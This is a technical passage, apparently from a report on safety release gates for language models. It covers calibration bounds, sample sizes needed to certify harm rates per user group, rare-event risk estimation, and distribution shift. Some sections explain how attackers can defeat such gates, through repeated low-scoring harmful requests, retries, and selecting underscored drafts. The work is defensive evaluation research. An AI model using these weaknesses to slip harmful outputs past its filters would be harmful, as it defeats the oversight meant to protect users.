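Suppose the gate releases a draft only if its score is below the threshold λ. If the score were perfectly multicalibrated, the drafts in each group with a given score would be harmful at exactly that rate, so the harmful fraction of the answers released in each group would be below λ.

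With an imperfect score, the bound needs an error term. Let e_G be the average gap between score and outcome in group G, weighted by how often each score occurs:

e_G = Σ P(s = v, given G) × |P(Y = 1, given s = v and G) − v|, summed over all values v.

Let ρ be the share of the group's requests that the gate releases. The share of the group's requests that end in a harmful output is

P(s < λ and Y = 1, given G) = Σ P(s = v, given G) × P(Y = 1, given s = v and G), summed over v < λ.

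Replacing each true rate with its score v changes the sum by at most e_G. After the replacement, every rate in the sum is below λ, so the whole sum is less than λρ + e_G. Dividing by ρ gives the harmful share of the answers released in the group:

P(Y = 1, given s < λ and G) < λ + e_G / ρ.

The error term grows as the gate releases fewer answers, because the few it releases could be the ones whose scores are too low. With a threshold of 1% and an average gap of half a percentage point, the bound is about 1.5% if the gate releases answers to 95% of the group's requests, 2% if it releases half and 6% if it releases a tenth.

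In the second example above, the average gap in Swahili is 4.2 points and the gate releases 30% of requests at a threshold of 5%. The bound is 19%, but the true rate is 9%. The bound is loose partly because the released drafts had scores of 2%, below the threshold, and partly because half of the average gap came from drafts that the gate refused. An operator who counts only the gaps below the threshold, and uses the average released score in place of λ, gets 2% + 7% = 9%, which is the true rate.

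Some definitions of multicalibration give weaker guarantees for small groups. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) multiply each group's average gap by the group's share of requests and bound the largest product. A bound of 0.1% allows an average gap of one point in medical requests, five points in Swahili requests, and 50 points in medical requests in Swahili. This is the dilution bound applied to errors in the score instead of harmful outputs.

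Conformal control instead leaves the scores unchanged and adjusts the threshold until the share of all requests that end in harm is low enough. Its bound has no error term at any sample size, even if the scores are meaningless as probabilities. A multicalibrated score lets the operator choose or change the threshold later, and it bounds the rate of harm among released answers, which is harder to control with conformal methods. Its weakness is the error term e_G, which the operator has to estimate from labelled data.

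### What the bound depends on

As with group thresholds, the operator must list the groups in advance, and the bound does not apply to an unlisted overlap such as medical questions in Swahili. No list can cover every group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that any imperfect predictor fails on some group, such as the cases it gets wrong.

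Theory asks for an enormous amount of data. The number of labelled examples in the theorem of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues grows in proportion to

log(m) / (τ^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where m is the number of groups. For a tolerance of 1% and a smallest group of 2%, this is about 35 trillion, leaving out the logarithm and an unspecified constant. A tolerance of 10% brings it down to about 110 million. Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm chooses each set after seeing the labels, so it can end up correcting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with differential privacy, a technique that restricts how much any one example can influence a result.

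Practical requirements are much lower, but small groups remain a problem. If the 200 Swahili examples in the calibration sample were spread evenly over ten scores, there would be 20 at each, and one harmful draft would change the measured rate at its score by five percentage points. Hansen and colleagues tested only groups that made up more than 0.5% of their data, because multicalibration algorithms tend to overfit smaller ones. Medical questions in Swahili, at 0.2%, would have been excluded. For groups of any size, the operator should measure e_G on examples that were not used to make the corrections.

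The score alone must also decide what the gate releases. If the operator applies a looser threshold to paying subscribers, the released Swahili answers are a mixture of two sets, and the bound holds only if Swahili-speaking subscribers and Swahili-speaking non-subscribers are both on the list of groups. A second model that overrides some refusals, like the one in the phone-agent system CORA, also breaks the bound. Writing ten drafts and submitting the one with the lowest score can break it too, because this favours drafts whose scores are too low by mistake. The operator therefore has to calibrate on drafts selected in the same way.

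Finally, the calibration guarantees require future requests to resemble the labelled ones. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold for adversarial prompts. An attacker who finds a harmful request with a score of 0.5% can send it repeatedly, pushing the share of harmful requests at that score above 0.5%.

### Early tests on correct answers

The first experiments with language models calibrated the probability that an answer is correct. The same methods can be applied unchanged to the probability that an output is harmful, though the errors may differ in size.

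Detommaso and colleagues used six question-answering datasets and four open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters. They got the initial score by asking a model whether an answer was true or false. Questions don't come with group labels, so the researchers made groups in two ways. They clustered the prompts by meaning, and they asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involved mathematics.

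The original correction algorithm overfitted, and Detommaso and colleagues changed it in three ways. Their version checks for gaps among all members of a group whose scores are above or below some value, rather than at one exact value. It rescales the scores in that set instead of shifting them all equally. It ends when the squared error on held-out data stops falling or the next set is too small. The first change suits a release gate particularly well because the gate releases the drafts that score below a threshold.

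They then checked calibration on 16 subjects from a standard test of knowledge, using groups made from the yes-or-no questions. The table gives the typical gap between score and accuracy in four subjects, in percentage points. (It is the square root of the average squared gap.)

| Subject | Untreated | Rescaled without groups | Original algorithm | Modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 | 10 | 21 | 9 |
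| Medicine | 25 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 29 | 15 |

The modified algorithm did better than simple rescaling in all 16 subjects, but usually only slightly. The original algorithm did worse than simple rescaling in 12 of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixing a badly calibrated score, and using the groups added a modest amount.

Groups mattered more in Liu and Wu's (2024) study of biographies, *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They had two 7-billion-parameter models write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in answers to real Google queries. They split the biographies into claims, labelled each claim true or false, and calibrated a confidence score for every claim. They used public data on the people, such as their sex, to define 77 overlapping groups. They calibrated on 80% of the people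 and tested on the other 20%, repeating this for ten random splits.

The next table shows typical gaps, in percentage points, for Llama 2, one of the models. The score was the share of repeated biographies that contained the same claim.

| Method | All claims | Average group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57 | 58 | 65 |
| Correction by score only | 9 | 13 | 28 |
| Correction by score and group | 2 | 5 | 12 |
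| Logistic regression on the score | 1.5 | 8 | 24 |
| Logistic regression with group terms | 1.2 | 3 | 8 |

Ordinary logistic regression looked almost perfectly calibrated over all claims but was off by 24 percentage points in one group. Liu and Wu describe that group's error as about 263 times the overall error, but they compare squared gaps, and in percentage points the ratio is about 16. Adding a term for each group, much as in the threshold formula for overlapping groups, cut the worst gap to eight points. In theory this regression guarantees only multiaccuracy, yet it outperformed the iterative algorithm. With limited data, a simple method with a weaker guarantee may give better calibrated scores.

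### Groups that nobody lists

Listing groups by hand is a burden for a company with hundreds of models. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that Meta uses to avoid this. The operator supplies features, such as a user's age and country, and the algorithm looks for the combinations in which the score is wrong.

MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The current score is an input, so a tree can isolate a set such as "Swahili requests with a score below 5%". Changing the scores can create new errors at the new values, so the algorithm repeats with the updated scores as input until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original score. Tax and colleagues define multicalibration over intervals of scores. The scores below a threshold form one such interval,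 so the definition directly gives a bound on released outputs.

They compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets of tabular records, such as census and mortgage data. For each method, they measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large set of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression, a standard method that ignores groups, and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On a short list of groups chosen by hand, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively. MCGrad still did best, although it was given only the features and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm was given the list of groups.

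In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, the MCGrad version significantly outperformed the existing version for 24, and Meta deployed those 24. On a second platform, MCGrad improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models and cut the typical error by about half. But calibration error rose by at least 8% for one model in ten, and by at least 26% for one in ten of the 65 models in a later round. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that did worse and mostly found engineering mistakes, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations. An operator whose labelled sample doesn't match live traffic would have the same problem.

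These production figures measure accuracy and overall calibration, so they are weaker evidence about individual groups than the public datasets are. MCGrad also can't find a group that the features don't describe. For example, its trees can't split on the language of a request if nobody records it.

### Does ordinary training already do this?

Good training may already solve most of the problem that multicalibration is meant to fix. If a small correction for some group would still lower a model's loss, training hasn't finished. Jin and colleagues prove that if the multicalibration error, in their measure, is above ε, then adjusting the score with group terms can lower the squared error by more than ε². A model whose loss such adjustments can't reduce must therefore be multicalibrated. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* extends this reasoning to neural networks,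 with groups that smaller networks can recognise. Jin and colleagues point out that the result assumes an ideal training procedure that nobody can carry out.

Hansen and colleagues tested multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On the five tabular datasets, the algorithms did not significantly improve worst-group calibration for simple neural networks. On medical spending records, for example, a small network's worst-group error rose from 8.6 to 10.4 percentage points after applying the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The algorithms did help models that were initially badly calibrated, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much.

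On images and text, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction was from 7 points to 2, on images of tissue samples. Finding settings that worked took many attempts, and each full search on 100,000 examples took one to two hours even for simple models. Holding back data for calibration also left less for training, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in one case. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group.

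The dataset closest to a release gate's task is Civil Comments, which contains online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Three studies trained the same small language model, DistilBERT, to recognise toxic comments, and measured its calibration in groups of comments that mention particular identities.

| Worst-group error, in percentage points | Untreated | Recalibrated without groups | Recalibrated with groups |
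|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | 11.9 | Not tested | 2.5 |
| Surana | 14.4 | 14.4 | Not tested |

The last row comes from *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026). The calibration error was only 1.3 points overall on 20,000 test comments, but between 3.9 and 14.4 points in each of eight identity groups. A standard recalibration method that ignores groups changed nothing, because the scores needed no adjustment overall.

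Those group errors are probably overestimates. The groups contain only 83 to 566 comments, and Surana sorts each group into 15 bins by score and averages the absolute gaps. Because the gaps are absolute, chance differences don't cancel out, so even a perfectly calibrated score would show some error, and more in smaller groups. The largest error is in the smallest group, comments that mention Jewish people.

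Other results from the same study don't depend on bins. The model misclassified comments that mention white people about 20 percentage points more often than comments that mention no identity. Setting aside the 30% of comments on which the model was least confident cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%, but left a gap of 11 points for comments that mention white people. Surana attributes the errors to the model treating identity words as signs of toxicity. In a release gate, scores that are too high for this reason would mainly cause needless refusals, because harmful outputs are released when scores are too low.

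Training methods designed to help the worst-off groups did not solve the problem. Giving rare groups more weight raised the calibration gap for comments that mention white people from 8 to 23 points. A method that focuses training on the group with the highest loss made the gaps statistically insignificant but raised the overall calibration error from 1.3 to 13.4 points.

Jin and colleagues reply to Hansen and colleagues that ordinary training often falls short and that recalibration is needed in general. Their method trains decision trees on the score and group membership, and it cut the worst-group error on comments from 11.9 points to 2.5. Correcting only the group averages, as multiaccuracy requires, left an error of 7.1 points. However, Jin and colleagues did not test a method that ignores groups, such as isotonic regression, which gave the best result in the corresponding experiment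 by Hansen and colleagues. Their toxicity result therefore doesn't show that using group information was necessary. Liu and Wu and Tax and colleagues provide better evidence, because both studies compared methods with and without group information and found large differences.

The objection is also weaker for release gates than for the models that Hansen and colleagues trained. Those models were trained on labels for the task they were tested on. A gate's score often comes from a ready-made guard model or from prompting a language model to rate the output, and neither has been trained on the operator's own labels. In the study by Liu and Wu, uncorrected scores from prompted language models were off by up to 47 points overall. Even training on the right labels may not fix the scores for a small group, because they have little effect on the total error. In the running example, correcting every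 Swahili score reduces the squared error by only 0.15%, an improvement that training could easily miss.

The best results are still too coarse for a strict limit on harm. If a group's average gap is 2.5 points and the gate releases answers to 90% of the group's requests, the error term in the bound is about 2.8 points. With a threshold of 1%, the operator could promise only that fewer than 3.8% of the released answers in that group are harmful. The true rate may be much lower, since large gaps may occur mostly at high scores, where the gate blocks the answer anyway. To find out, the operator needs enough labelled drafts from that group with scores below the threshold.

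## The smallest rate that can be certified in a group

All the methods so far need labelled examples from the group they protect. In a small group, the number of those examples usually limits the guarantee more than the choice of method does.

### The floor of 1/(n + 1)

The counting rule accepts a threshold only if (H + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. H can't be lower than zero, so a group with n labelled examples can't support a target below

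1/(n + 1).

A target of 1% therefore needs at least 99 examples, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. In the running example, the 200 Swahili examples support targets down to 0.50%, but the 20 Swahili medical examples only support targets down to 4.8%. Feng and colleagues calibrated a phone agent on 1,075 steps, so they could not have set a target below 0.093%.

Above the floor, the guaranteed limit rises in steps as large as the floor itself. With 198 examples and a 1% target, the threshold must block every harmful draft in the sample, and the chance of harm is at most 1/199, about half the target. With one more example, the threshold may let through one harmful draft, and the limit becomes 2/200, or exactly 1%. Aldirawi and Guo prove that no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the examples can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case. An operator with a 1% target is therefore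 better off collecting 99, 199 or 299 examples than slightly fewer.

### Why a cleverer rule can't get below the floor

Because of this floor, the counting rule refuses every Swahili medical request when the sample has only 20 such drafts, even if all 20 were harmless. Aldirawi and Guo prove that any deterministic rule must do the same if it uses only the group's own data and guarantees a 1% rate for every exchangeable source of requests. They call this the local-support barrier.

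If a rule has only 20 harmless drafts to work from, it must set its threshold at zero to meet the 1% guarantee. Suppose it instead sets a threshold t above zero. If those 20 drafts and one harmful draft that scores below t are put in random order, the harmful draft has a 1/21 chance of coming last, which makes it the draft for the next request. The rule then sets the threshold at t, based on the 20 harmless drafts, and releases the harmful one. The chance of harm is therefore at least 1/21, or about 4.8%, which breaks the guarantee.

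Aldirawi and Guo prove a stronger result for deterministic rules that ignore the order of the examples and can choose any threshold in a continuous range: below the floor, such a rule must refuse everything, whatever the sample contains.

A randomized rule can get below this limit, but again only by choosing at random which answers to release. After 20 harmless drafts, it could release the next one with probability 21%, which reduces the chance of harm in the shuffled example to 21% × 1/21, or 1%.

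The barrier is a worst-case result. The true harmful-output rate for Swahili medical answers could be zero, but 20 examples can't establish that it is below 1%. The operator also can't count each group's examples and then choose the lowest target that the count allows. Aldirawi and Guo fix the target in advance and note that choosing it afterwards would need a separate proof.

### Three times as much data for 95% confidence

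The floor applies to a guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples. With the minimum of 99 examples, about 37% of calibration samples give a threshold whose true rate is above 1%, if harmful drafts are plentiful and scores don't tie. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that when many groups each have little data, a substantial fraction of them can miss the target in any one calibration.

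An operator who wants 95% confidence in one group's threshold needs more examples. If the sample contains no harmful releases, the binomial sum behind the earlier 95% rule shrinks to one term, (1 − α)ⁿ, and the operator needs it to be at most 5%:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

Certifying with 95% confidence that a group's rate of harmful outputs is at most 1% takes at least 299 examples from that group, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. For a limit α, the number is about ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α), or roughly 3/α, which is three times the number needed for a guarantee that holds only on average. The sample may contain harmful drafts as long as the gate would hold them all back, so the operator can set the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring harmful draft. Letting one harmful draft through raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 examples to 473.

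The same arithmetic shows how much a safety test with no failures can establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, but the largest has only 2,100, too few to support a 0.1% limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on a 520-prompt suite 59% of the time.

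These figures also assume independent examples. If a test has ten prompts from each template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, Kaur's approximate correction divides the sample size by 1.9 to get the effective sample size. The operator would then need about 570 prompts instead of 299.

### Fifty groups at once

If 50 groups each have a separate 95% bound, the confidence that all 50 bounds hold can be below 95%. Each bound may fail in up to 5% of calibration samples, so on average as many as 2.5 of them could be wrong.

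The simplest correction uses the fact that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual chances. If each of the 50 bounds fails with probability at most 0.1%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. The requirement for a 1% limit becomes

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.001, so n ≥ 688 in every group.

This works however the groups overlap. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests the same correction for a system that must pass several error limits before it may process documents automatically.

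| Limit on the rate | On average | 95% confidence, one group | 95% confidence, 50 groups at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Adding groups increases the number of examples needed per group much less than lowering the limit does. With a 1% limit, going from 50 groups to 500 raises the requirement from 688 to 917 examples per group, whereas lowering the limit to 0.1% requires ten times as many.

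The next table applies these formulas to the invented assistant. It shows the lowest rate that each group's examples could support if the gate released none of the harmful drafts in the sample.

| Group | Examples | On average | 95% confidence | 95% confidence, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| Medical | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Swahili | 200 | 0.50% | 1.49% | 3.4% |
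| Swahili and medical | 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% | 29% |

The Swahili sample supports the 1% target on average but not with 95% confidence, and the Swahili medical sample does not support it in either sense. The operator could give small groups a larger share of the 5% chance of failure, but the Swahili limit would still be at least 1.49% even if Swahili received the whole 5%.

### Pooling small groups

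Pooling data from small groups gives a guarantee only on their average rate, as it did for the rare credential role in the tool-call experiments. Ten equally common languages with 20 examples each provide 200 in total, which is enough to certify a 1% limit on their average rate, but one of them could still have a rate of 10%.

Ding and colleagues try to pool only groups that behave alike. In their work on image classifiers, the groups are the true classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single threshold with a 90% target covered the right label for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs. Their method uses part of the data to cluster classes with similar score distributions, then uses the rest to calibrate one threshold for each cluster. In tests on four datasets with up to 1,000 classes, it typically did better than using one threshold for all classes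 or a separate one for each class.

A cluster's guarantee holds exactly for each of its classes only if they all have the same score distribution, and it holds approximately if the distributions are close. Twenty examples are too few to check this for a release gate. If the gate's true harmful-output rate in a group were 5%, a sample of 20 would contain no harmful release 36% of the time, and the group would look as safe as one with a rate of zero. When a class has too little data to be clustered, Ding and colleagues use the threshold for the whole population, which leaves the smallest groups with no guarantee of their own.

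Another compromise is to set a threshold between the group's own threshold and the shared one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) does this for datasets with thousands of plant and animal species, many of them rare. The method guarantees only the overall average, so any improvement for rare groups has to be checked by experiment.

A third approach treats the groups as exchangeable, as if each language were a random draw from a population of languages. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, which becomes very cautious when there are few groups. The floor now depends on the number of groups instead of the number of examples, because the new language could be the one bad language among them. With a 1% target, the method would need at least 99 other languages for calibration. Its guarantee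 is also an average over languages, so it doesn't bound the rate in any one language, such as Swahili.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) combines a small real sample with a large one from a related group or a generative model. For the gate, the large sample could be English medical requests. The large sample refines the threshold, but the real examples limit how far the threshold can move. If the two groups' scores have similar distributions, the error rate is close to the target. A second guarantee holds however different the distributions are, but its limit on the error rate changes in steps of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of real examples. With 20 Swahili medical examples, that limit would be at least 4.8% if the gate still released some outputs. The English data can therefore make the gate more useful, but a 1% guarantee would depend on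 the assumption that English and Swahili scores have similar distributions.

Labelling more of the small group's own requests avoids that assumption. The invented assistant receives 200 medical questions in Swahili a day, so it gets 299 in a day and a half and 688 in three and a half days. The operator doesn't have to label all the other traffic, but it does need judges who can assess medical answers in Swahili. It must also give the extra examples less weight when it sets the overall threshold, because at full weight they would distort it.

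Ruling out harm in part of the traffic also lets the operator use fewer labels. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proves part of a program correct and tests only the rest, which reduces the number of tests in proportion. Suppose the assistant answered 90% of a group's requests with text that experts had already approved as harmless in that use. Certifying a harm rate of at most 1% on the remaining requests would limit the whole group's rate to 0.1%, and the operator would need 299 examples from those requests instead of 2,995 from the whole group.

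### Harms too rare to sample

For the most severe harms, even 0.1% is far too high. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical ceiling for a benchmark. If all of them passed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful-output rate would be 0.003%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a rate of 0.003% would mean about 75,000 harmful outputs a day. Certifying a rate of one in a billion by ordinary sampling would take about three billion tests without a failure.

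A developer can estimate smaller rates for a single prompt, because it can run the model on that prompt as often as it likes and read the probability of each output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this access to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the original model writes a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model writes it once in ten, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an answer.

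The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Probabilities this small matter when people ask the same question many times. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer when Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each.

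This method gives an estimate, not an upper bound. The estimate is right on average, but if the altered model seldom writes one kind of harmful answer that the original model does write, most runs will miss that kind and give an estimate that is too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which is too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

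A low estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about similar prompts. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was just under one in a million. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 19%. Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the random split put rewordings of the same questions in both sets, so this test was easier than predicting the risk of new questions from live traffic.

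Newer estimators can measure rarer events, but still only for one prompt at a time. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the event more often and then reweight its outputs. In their most easily verified tests, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small early language model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to set a strict limit.

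Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through a batch of answers, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the others. It weights each unfinished answer so that the final estimate is correct on average. Copying the wrong answers makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

### Certain lower bounds

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a bound on the risk of a harmful answer that can't fail by chance, but it is a lower bound. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a tree. The method explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Any branches it misses could only add to the total, so the true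 probability is at least this high. The bound holds only if the judge labels the branches correctly and an answer, once harmful, stays harmful whatever follows.

For a question about robbing banks, the method found a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.2 3B at one setting. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answers, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 10%. The method proves that harm is possible and supplies examples that the developer can use in training, but it can't show that the model is safe on that prompt. To get an upper bound of 1% from the same tree, the developer would have to find harmless answers that together make up 99% of the probability.

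### Bounds over a population of prompts

Deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs over the prompts that people actually send. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of a failure of a kind that testers have not yet seen. Testers draw inputs independently from a fixed population and update the bound after each test. They can stop as soon as it falls below their limit, because the bound is valid after all tests simultaneously. The method still requires large samples, because every failure is of an unseen kind until the first one appears, so the bound after n tests without a failure can't be much lower than 3/n.

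Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict a lower bound on how many times a model can answer a prompt before it produces something unsafe, which serves as a kind of upper bound on risk. A regression model makes a first prediction for each prompt. Davidov and colleagues then sample repeated answers to some of the calibration prompts and adjust the predictions until, for an estimated 90% of prompts, the model gives at least the predicted number of answers before an unsafe one.

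The test of the method used 99,442 sentence openings from a public toxicity dataset. Llama 3.2 1B completed them, and a classifier labelled the completions toxic or not. The calibrated predictions held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget tested. A simpler way of dividing the samples failed when the budget was small.

The 90% is a share of prompts, so the guarantee can hold even when many answers are unsafe. Suppose the method predicts at least 1,000 safe answers for every prompt. If one prompt in ten always produces an unsafe answer and the others never do, the prediction is right for 90% of prompts, yet 10% of answers are unsafe. All the failures could be in one language, and Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't hold within subgroups.

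Calibrating separately in each group would require many more prompts, because sampling more answers to the same prompt doesn't make up for untested prompts. The theorem subtracts an error term from the 90%. At 95% confidence, with about 20,000 calibration prompts as in the toxicity experiment, that term is at least three percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take more than 200,000 prompts from each group.

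## How exchangeability fails, and what a known shift leaves standing

More labelled examples tighten a bound only if the next request is exchangeable with them. The proof of conformal risk control uses this assumption only in its third step, which requires the next request to be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples. Live traffic can violate this requirement in at least four ways, and an operator who knows what changed can correct for some of the effects.

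### Four ways to break the proof

The mildest failure is a change in the mix of languages. If Swahili grows from 2% to 10% of requests, the next request has a 10% chance of being in Swahili, but Swahili still makes up only 2% of the calibration sample. The n + 1 examples no longer have equal chances of coming last, and in the earlier example the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. Within each language the chances are still equal, so separate thresholds for each language keep their guarantees.

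A new population of users can break exchangeability within a group as well as overall. Suppose a hospital adopts the assistant, and its nurses ask for exact doses where the public mostly asked about side effects. Both kinds of question belong to the medical group, but the group's 1,000 calibration examples may include none like the nurses' questions. Drafts with the same risk score may also be harmful more often than before. The equal-chances step then fails even within the medical group. An old threshold may still work, as role thresholds did when Rahman and colleagues tried them on a new set of tools, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

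Context can break exchangeability even if the questions stay the same. The proof compares losses, which depend on risk scores, and a model may score the same question differently after a long conversation or after reading another model's answer. If the operator calibrated on questions asked alone, scores given in these contexts come from a different distribution than the calibration scores.

When a user retries after each refusal, the next request depends on the threshold. The operator computed the threshold from the first n examples, so those examples influence that request.

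### A thousand attempts

Retrying would be a problem even if every attempt met its own bound, because the bound covers one request at a time. If each attempt independently has a chance q of ending in harm, the chance of at least one harmful output in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.1%, this is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% after 1,000. To keep the chance over 1,000 attempts at 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per attempt. That takes about 99,500 labelled examples because of the 1/(n + 1) floor.

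Real attempts are seldom independent, so a limit of 0.1% per attempt is compatible with very different chances of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If every attempt has the same outcome, the user's chance is at most 0.1%, the same as for a single attempt. If exactly one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success but the user is certain to succeed.

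A repeatable failure is worse. Suppose the gate never changes, and for one request the model always writes a harmful draft that scores below the threshold. If a user finds this request on the 1,000th attempt and then sends it another 99,000 times, at least 99% of that user's outputs are harmful. The rate approaches 100% as the user keeps sending it, so no bound below 100% can hold for that user's requests.

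The invented assistant almost certainly has such failures. The counting rule let through 99 harmful drafts in the calibration sample, and each can be repeated if the model and the score give the same result every time. If one user sent the request behind one of those drafts 2,000 times a day, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 2.9%. This doesn't contradict the marginal guarantee, which assumes that the request turns up only as often as it does in ordinary traffic.

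### Why more groups don't help

An operator might hope to contain such a user by listing more groups. But a group guarantee bounds an average over the requests that the group normally sends:

P(harm, given G) = Σ P(request x, given G) × P(harm, given x), summed over all requests x in G.

An adversary ignores the first factor and chooses the request with the largest second factor. In the running example, the system meets the 1% target if it produces 20 harmful outputs a day from 2,000 Swahili requests. Someone who sends only Swahili requests like the 20 that led to those outputs could get a harmful output close to 100% of the time.

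Splitting the Swahili requests into smaller groups leaves the same problem in each group, unless all the requests in a group are equally risky. In practice, that could mean one group per request, and new requests would then have no group. A 1% target also needs at least 99 labelled examples in each group, so a sample of 10,000 can support at most 101 groups that don't overlap.

### A bound for small shifts

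If the new traffic is close to the old, the guarantee weakens gradually. The usual measure of closeness is total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P be the distribution of the calibration examples and Q that of the next request. For any fixed threshold, "this request ends in a released harmful output" is an event, so its probability under Q is at most TV(P, Q) higher than under P. Averaging over calibration samples gives

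P(the next request ends in a released harmful output) ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

The argument holds only if the next request is independent of the calibration sample, so it doesn't cover users who change their requests in response to the gate. A guarantee for a group depends on the distance between old and new requests within that group.

The bound can be very loose. When Swahili grows from 2% to 10% of requests and nothing else changes, the distance is up to eight percentage points. The bound is then 9%, although the true rate is 1.4%, because the bound has to hold even if every additional Swahili request ends in harm.

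The bound can be tightened by counting only the part of the shift that affects the loss. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves that the drop in coverage depends on the distance between the distributions of scores, which can be far smaller than the distance between the distributions of raw data. For the gate, the score is the number T used earlier, which equals the risk score for a harmful draft and 2 for a harmless one. Only 9% of Swahili drafts are harmful in the example, so the distribution of T moves by at most 9% of eight points, or 0.72 points. This lowers the bound from 9% to 1.72%.

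The general bound from Barber and colleagues doesn't require independent data, but when the data are independent it is about twice the distance rather than the distance itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for risk control that sums the distances over all n calibration examples instead of averaging them. With 10,000 examples, a distance of 0.01 percentage points each adds 100 percentage points to the bound, so the simple version above is far more useful when the examples share one distribution.

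The added premise, that the distance is small, is difficult to check. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which derives the simple bound for coverage, calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the two densities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces that distance with the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores, which is often much smaller and gives a tighter bound. But measuring either distance for T requires labelled drafts from the new traffic, and an operator who has those can usually recalibrate instead.

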